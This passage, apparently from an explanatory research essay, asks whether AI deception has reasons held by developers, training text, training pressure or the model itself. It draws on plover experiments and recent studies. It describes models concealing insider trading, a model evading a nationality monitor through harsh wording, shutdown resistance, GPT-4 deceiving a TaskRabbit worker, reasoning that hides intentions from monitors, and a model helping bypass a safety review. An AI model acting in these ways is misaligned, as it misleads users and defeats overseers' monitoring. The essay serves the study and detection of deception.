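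More often, the idea appears under another name. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) borrows a "functional" account of deception from research on animals, because nobody has settled whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models. *Making the “stance” explicit*, a blog post, applies Dennett's stances to AI and repeats the researcher Alex Turner's point that training an agent toward behavior that earns reward does not imply that the agent has reward as its goal. Similarly, a moth does not have the goal of startling birds, even if its ancestors survived because their eyespots startled them.

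### How far training resembles natural selection

The arithmetic of the bluffing example would also describe two competing types of organism if the approval rates were rates of reproduction. But ordinary training adjusts one network rather than selecting from a population of models. The algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the score, then adjusts all the weights at once. The model's possible answers are what vary and compete. El and Zou's simpler method, which discards the losing message, is closer to Darwinian selection, though the winning message still has its effect only by adjusting a single network.

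A free-floating rationale requires only that a behavior became common because of one of its effects, so the concept still applies despite this difference. But all of a network's behaviors depend on the same weights, so strengthening one behavior can change others that nobody scored. After training only as prosecutors, the models of Wei and colleagues also fabricated more when they played a house seller or a nutritionist. Fabrication had been rewarded in the courtroom, which explains why the models did it there. Training had never rewarded it in conversations about nutrition, where it was a side effect. Genes that affect several traits cause the same complication in biology.

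Natural selection has no goal, whereas trainers choose what to reward and can foresee some of the results. Lehman and colleagues compare the usual method in digital evolution to horse breeding, in which selection reflects human goals, and add that experimenters often overestimate how well their chosen measure captures what they want. Trainers can know their goal without foreseeing what will satisfy the measure. Farmers have weeded rice paddies by hand for many generations, and in some places barnyard grass has come to look like young rice, because the farmers pulled up the plants they could recognize as weeds. The farmers had a good reason for weeding, but they never had in mind the reason for the resemblance, which is that it protects the grass from being pulled up.

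Developers who discover that their raters favor bluffs can improve the checking. If they leave the checking as it is because confident answers please customers, the reason for the bluffing is no longer free-floating, since the developers now have it in mind and it influences what they do.

Imitation is a larger departure from the biological case. A language model learns from text by people who bluffed, advertised and argued for clients, often knowing exactly why, whereas moths did not get their eyespots by imitating anyone. Even before reinforcement learning, the question-answering model in Wen's study made up evidence. Selection only filters, as Dennett conceded, and much of what it filters in a language model comes from human authors. The reason a bluff first appeared may therefore differ from the reason bluffing became common.

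### Four possible holders of a reason

A sales pitch from El and Zou's experiment shows why it matters whose reason was behind a behavior. After training, one model described a case for a sports watch as made of soft, flexible silicone, although the product description had not mentioned silicone.

The developers could have had the reason for this behavior in mind. A company might train its model to invent attractive details because they sell, and the model would then be carrying out the company's deception. El and Zou did not intend this, since they told their models to be truthful.

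The people who wrote the training text might instead have had the reason. Advertisements for watch cases often mention silicone, partly because many watch cases are made of it. A model that repeats the phrase is copying a habit that made sense for other products.

Alternatively, nobody may have had the reason in mind. Invented materials may have won over the simulated customers, and training may have strengthened the habit for that reason alone. If so, we would expect pitches with invented materials to win more often than similar pitches without them, and the habit to fade if the customers could check the facts.

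Finally, the model itself may have represented that the claim would help make the sale, and that representation may have helped cause the claim. *Evolving Deception* (2026) draws this kind of conclusion about AI agents that competed in a bidding game, based on what the agents wrote in their reflections.

More than one of these answers can be true at once. A model may copy a trick from its training text, repeat it more often because it scores well, and later come to represent what the trick is good for. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) requires more before the reason can be called the model's own. It requires evidence that a deceptive objective belongs to the model itself and did not merely come from its training and prompt, and it finds that no existing experiment provides this. A represented reason, as defined here, requires less. A poker player may have learned to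 bluff from her father and be playing only on a friend's dare, but she has a reason for raising if her expectation that her opponent will fold helps cause her to raise.

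## How to tell whether an AI system represents the reason for its behavior

A behavior can have a free-floating rationale whether or not the individual also has the reason in mind. Researchers have to study the individual to find out whether it does. Ethologists had already tried this with the broken-wing display, partly because of a remark Dennett made at a workshop. He said that birds that feign injury are simply performing an innate response. This intrigued the ethologist Carolyn Ristau, who began a series of field experiments.

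### What plovers do when nobody follows

Ristau studied piping plovers, which are small shorebirds, on an island off the coast of Virginia. A person walked near a bird's eggs or chicks, sometimes following the bird when it displayed and sometimes not. Ristau reasoned that if the plover wanted to lead the intruder away, it should display in a suitable direction, watch the intruder, and change its behavior if the intruder did not follow.

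In 44 of 45 cases, following the bird to the end of its display would have taken the intruder farther from the nest or chicks. The birds looked back over their shoulders as they fluttered. When the intruder did not follow, the bird stopped displaying and approached again in 17 of 31 cases, and continued or intensified its display in another 9. The intruder followed in only five cases, and the bird did not approach again in any of them.

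Veit (2025), in *Pathological complexity and the function of consciousness in nature part 2*, describes these plovers as using the display strategically rather than reflexively. Their behavior depended on whether the display was working, while a bird with only a built-in reaction would have kept fluttering regardless.

Ristau's results do not exclude the possibility that selection produced a more elaborate reflex, with "go back if the intruder isn't following" as an extra rule. But, as in Bennett's unity condition, a single goal would account for all the birds' adjustments, while a reflex would need another rule for each new circumstance. Dennett, who thought that having a reason is a matter of degree, could say that the plover has one to a somewhat greater degree than an animal with a simple reflex.

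Even a plover that wants an intruder to leave may not understand why its broken-wing display works. If the intruder does not follow, the plover walks or flies back to it normally, which a bird with a broken wing could not do. Ristau found this perplexing. A bird trying to make the intruder believe it was injured would presumably avoid showing that it was not. The plover may therefore represent that the display draws intruders away, while the reason for looking *injured* remains free-floating.

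### Passive, conditioned and tactical deception

In 1986, Mitchell proposed levels for classifying deception in animals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) adapts them to AI systems. Deception is passive when the deceiver cannot stop it, as with a stick insect that looks like a stick. It is conditioned when it responds to circumstances but an instinct or a learned habit is enough to explain it, as when an opossum plays dead. Mitchell put instincts and learned habits on separate levels, but Smith, Chughtai and Nanda merge them because the distinction has no obvious counterpart in a language model. Deception is tactical when the deceiver acts because of the effect on another's state of mind, as a bluffing poker player does.

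It is hard to tell conditioned deception from tactical deception. A dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. It may be manipulating its owner's beliefs, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is clearly skeptical. If it keeps whining, the behavior is probably conditioned. They similarly conclude that a model that researchers trained to answer incorrectly whenever the user's name was Alice misleads her, but probably isn't trying to make her believe anything in particular.

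Smith and his coauthors are less sure about a model that Farquhar and colleagues trained to summarize loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. The training rewarded favoring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalized any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of the disfavored nationalities in more critical language, which the monitor did not catch. It might have planned this or acquired a reflex to write harshly about some people. Smith and his coauthors would guess a reflex, because the training was so narrow, but they say only further investigation could settle it. Either way, the rationale for the harsh wording is that it conveyed the rewarded information without triggering the penalty.

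### Does deception require a state of mind?

In *AI Deception*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) define deception by its effects. They call a signal deceptive if it gives the receiver a belief that differs from the sender's, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the sender. The sender does not have to intend any of this. To distinguish deception from hallucination, in which a model makes things up for no particular purpose, they look for falsehoods that become more likely as they become more useful, recur in similar situations, and change what the receiver does. The bluffing model from the previous section could meet all these conditions through training alone.

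Ward and colleagues, in a 2023 paper, require intent, which they define by what the agent would have done if the outcome had been guaranteed. Suppose the poker player's opponent were certain to think she had a strong hand whatever she did. If she would then not raise, she had been raising to create that belief; otherwise, she had some other reason. This definition is useful because a researcher can look for intent by changing the agent's circumstances, without asking the agent what it was thinking.

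In *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, a work in progress, Thormann argues that purely behavioral definitions cannot reliably separate deception from error. Unicode has no seahorse emoji, but people on internet forums insist that it does. A model could learn this falsehood from the forums and represent it as true, just as it represents Paris as the capital of France. If a user asked about the emoji, the model would confirm that it exists and link to a forum post. The user would then have a false belief, and convincing the user may even serve the model's goal of getting good feedback, but the model would simply have made a mistake.

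Thormann criticizes Tarsney's and Dung's definitions of deception, which do not refer to the deceiver's beliefs. The definition by Chen and colleagues gives the right result in the seahorse case because the user's belief matches the model's. But this requires attributing a belief to the model, which is one of the things functional definitions were meant to avoid.

Tarsney had already argued that a system able to talk people into harmful things is dangerous whatever is going on inside it. Thormann agrees, but expects a system to be better at this if it tracks what its listeners believe. He therefore proposes weaker versions of belief and desire that simple machines can have. In this sense, a belief and a desire are states that can vary separately and that together produce behavior that would bring about what is desired if the belief were true. A thermostat barely qualifies, because its temperature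 reading and target setting can change independently and its behavior depends on both. An alarm call that always triggers flight does not qualify. A strategic deceiver needs to represent that a claim is false, want someone to believe it, and represent that its own behavior will make them believe it.

Thormann adds that such states must exist *because* they guide behavior in this way, whether a designer intended it or training favored it. So a represented reason can itself have a free-floating rationale. For example, training may keep a model's representation of what its listener knows because using it earned a higher score, although nobody, including the model, represented this.

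### Experiments that change whether deceiving pays

In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen ran the AI counterpart of Ristau's experiment. They had 18 language models play simple games in which each player chooses between two actions. The model chose first, then sent the other player a message about its choice before that player chose. The basic instructions didn't mention deception. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and counted how often the message contradicted the action.

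In the main game, one player could win only at the other's expense, so a misleading message could benefit its sender. In one comparison every payoff was zero, and in another the other player had already chosen before the message arrived, so lying couldn't help. Eleven of the 18 models misrepresented their choices significantly more often in the main game than with zero payoffs, and the same eleven did so more often when the message could still influence the other player. The contrast with a cooperative game was weaker.

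The highest rate of misrepresentation in the main game was about 50%. Taylor and Bergen note that a perfectly rational player facing another would deceive half the time. A player who flipped a coin to decide what to write would do the same, but its behavior would not change with the order of turns. The comparisons are therefore better evidence than the rate itself. They show that many of these models, some now quite old, were sensitive to whether deceiving could help. Taylor and Bergen do not think this reveals anything about intentions. The models had learned from a great deal of human writing about games and negotiations, and may have learned when people bluff, without representing why people do it.

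*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) warns that less careful studies can reach badly wrong conclusions. It compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. But when the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see.

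A well-known anecdote about GPT-4 has a similar weakness. The model reportedly pretended to be a blind person so that a worker on the site TaskRabbit would solve a puzzle meant to block bots. Retellings often omit that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing. Summerfield and colleagues also ask for better control conditions. When a model with conflicting instructions sometimes resists being shut down, they want to know whether it is just as inconsistent when its instructions conflict about which of two desserts to recommend. If so, the shutdown result may only show that models handle contradictory instructions inconsistently.

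In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (September 2026), Shkolnikov tries to rule out such mundane explanations one at a time, using two open models, Gemma and Qwen. When he told a model to choose a number secretly and later asked for it, the answers were spread over all ten options, so there had been no secret choice to reveal or lie about. He also found that a model can give a false answer while scoring the true one higher, because it picks its words partly at random. He therefore measured which answer a model scored higher before it picked one.

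In his most revealing test, a model played a trading system that had acted on a confidential tip. It then had to state, in a report to a manager named Amy, whether it had received inside information. Sometimes Amy knew nothing about the tip, and sometimes she had already seen it. With the payoff held neutral, Gemma's preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher when Amy didn't know, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. The poker player would also bluff less if she learned that her opponent had seen her cards.

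But the result depended heavily on how the questions were worded. The differences were 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positively framed questions, but only 8 and 1 with negatively framed ones. Someone with a fact to hide has the same reason to hide it however the question is phrased. In an exploratory comparison, Shkolnikov also found that telling the model to maximize returns increased concealment even when concealment would lose money. The instruction may have led the model to play a type of character, the unscrupulous trader, rather than to pursue a goal.

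None of his designs met his stricter standard of showing that the deceptive objective was the model's own. But the experiment with Amy is some evidence that the model represented a reason for its behavior, at least under some phrasings.

### Reasons that models write down

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, see this as an opportunity to check AI systems for an intent to misbehave, though an imperfect and possibly fragile one. If a model writes that it will hide a trade because its manager would object, and then hides the trade, it seems to have stated its reason for doing so.

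But the reason a model states may not be the one that caused its behavior. Anthropic's widely cited *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested this by giving models hints to the answers of multiple-choice questions. The hints often changed the models' answers, but their written reasoning mentioned relying on them in only 20–30% of cases, according to Summerfield and colleagues. In an example from *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a misleading hint changes the model's answer but barely changes its reasoning. A model that omits a hint isn't necessarily hiding it, but a monitor would miss the hint's influence either way.

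How much a model's written reasoning affects its answer depends partly on how hard the task is. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered one step of a small model's reasoning and made it continue from there. When they altered numbers in grade-school math problems, the model gave a wrong answer about 4% of the time. With harder arithmetic, it did so 64.5% of the time. By analogy, a model may have to write out its reasoning to carry out a scheme with many steps, but it could produce a simple bluff without leaving any trace of it in the written reasoning.

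Reasoning that affects the answer may still omit other causes of it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) therefore also requires faithful reasoning to disclose every critical cause of the conclusion. Training can make such omissions more common. Summerfield and colleagues cite a study in which monitoring the reasoning to prevent cheating apparently taught models to keep their intentions out of it. The omission could then also have a free-floating rationale, since leaving cheating out of the reasoning avoids the penalty for mentioning it.

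A model's later explanations of its behavior are even weaker evidence. In Shkolnikov's experiments, models that had picked an option at random then explained why they had chosen it.

A better check is whether an explanation predicts what happens when circumstances change. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applies this check to thousands of behaviors that nobody had planted. Gemma, for example, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", which did not describe what they did. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred once in 30 attempts. In another case, a model helped an employee secretly get around a safety review, and the investigation traced this to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold". Someone who saw only the behavior might have thought the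 model had a reason to oppose the review.

Written reasoning may also become less informative. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models had little control over what they write in their reasoning, which limits their ability to disguise it. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* predicted that monitoring would get harder, because stronger models can do more without writing anything down and further training can increase their control over what they write.

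### What depends on the answer

Suppose an AI model that sells phones overstates a phone's battery life. If this is a conditioned habit, the model will probably do it even to a customer who has the specifications open, and perhaps when someone who already owns the phone asks about it. If the model represents that the claim helps make sales, it should drop the claim for the well-informed customer and may find a different falsehood. We can expect the habit to carry over to situations that resemble training, whether or not it is useful there, while a represented reason can carry over to situations that look entirely different, as long as misleading someone would help.

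Whether a model represents the reason for its behavior also affects what a detector could find. If the model misinforms customers only out of habit, a detector of deceptive intent may correctly find none while the model keeps misinforming them. Smith and colleagues warn that reflexive and strategic deception may have little in common inside a model, so a detector that catches one may miss the other. Developers who test a detector on a model trained to mislead people named Alice may learn little about whether the detector would catch a model that deceives strategically.

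If a model does represent a reason for its behavior, a detector must also show that this representation helps cause the behavior. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it works. Such tools had helped investigators uncover behaviors that researchers had deliberately trained into models, but with naturally occurring behaviors, none of the three improved an AI agent's predictions of which changes to a prompt would affect the model's behavior. The tools usually detected both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behavior, but almost never indicated that the feature caused the behavior. Similarly, finding that the sales model represents what a customer doesn't know would not prove that this is why it exaggerates.

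Finally, whether a model represents the reason for its behavior affects whether correcting the reward is enough. Smith and colleagues think developers can probably reduce flattery by measuring it and adjusting the usual training, since a model that flatters out of habit doesn't resist the change. Similarly, if the sales model exaggerates only out of habit, the exaggeration should fade when developers check its claims against the specifications and penalize the false ones. A model that represents why it exaggerates might instead be truthful wherever it expects a check and exaggerate elsewhere.

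However, that pattern would not prove that the model represents the reason. Ofria's digital organisms behaved in much the same way without any concept of a test, but their behavior depended on the particular inputs the test supplied. Developers could find out whether the model represents the reason by telling it about a kind of check that never appeared in its training and seeing whether its claims change.
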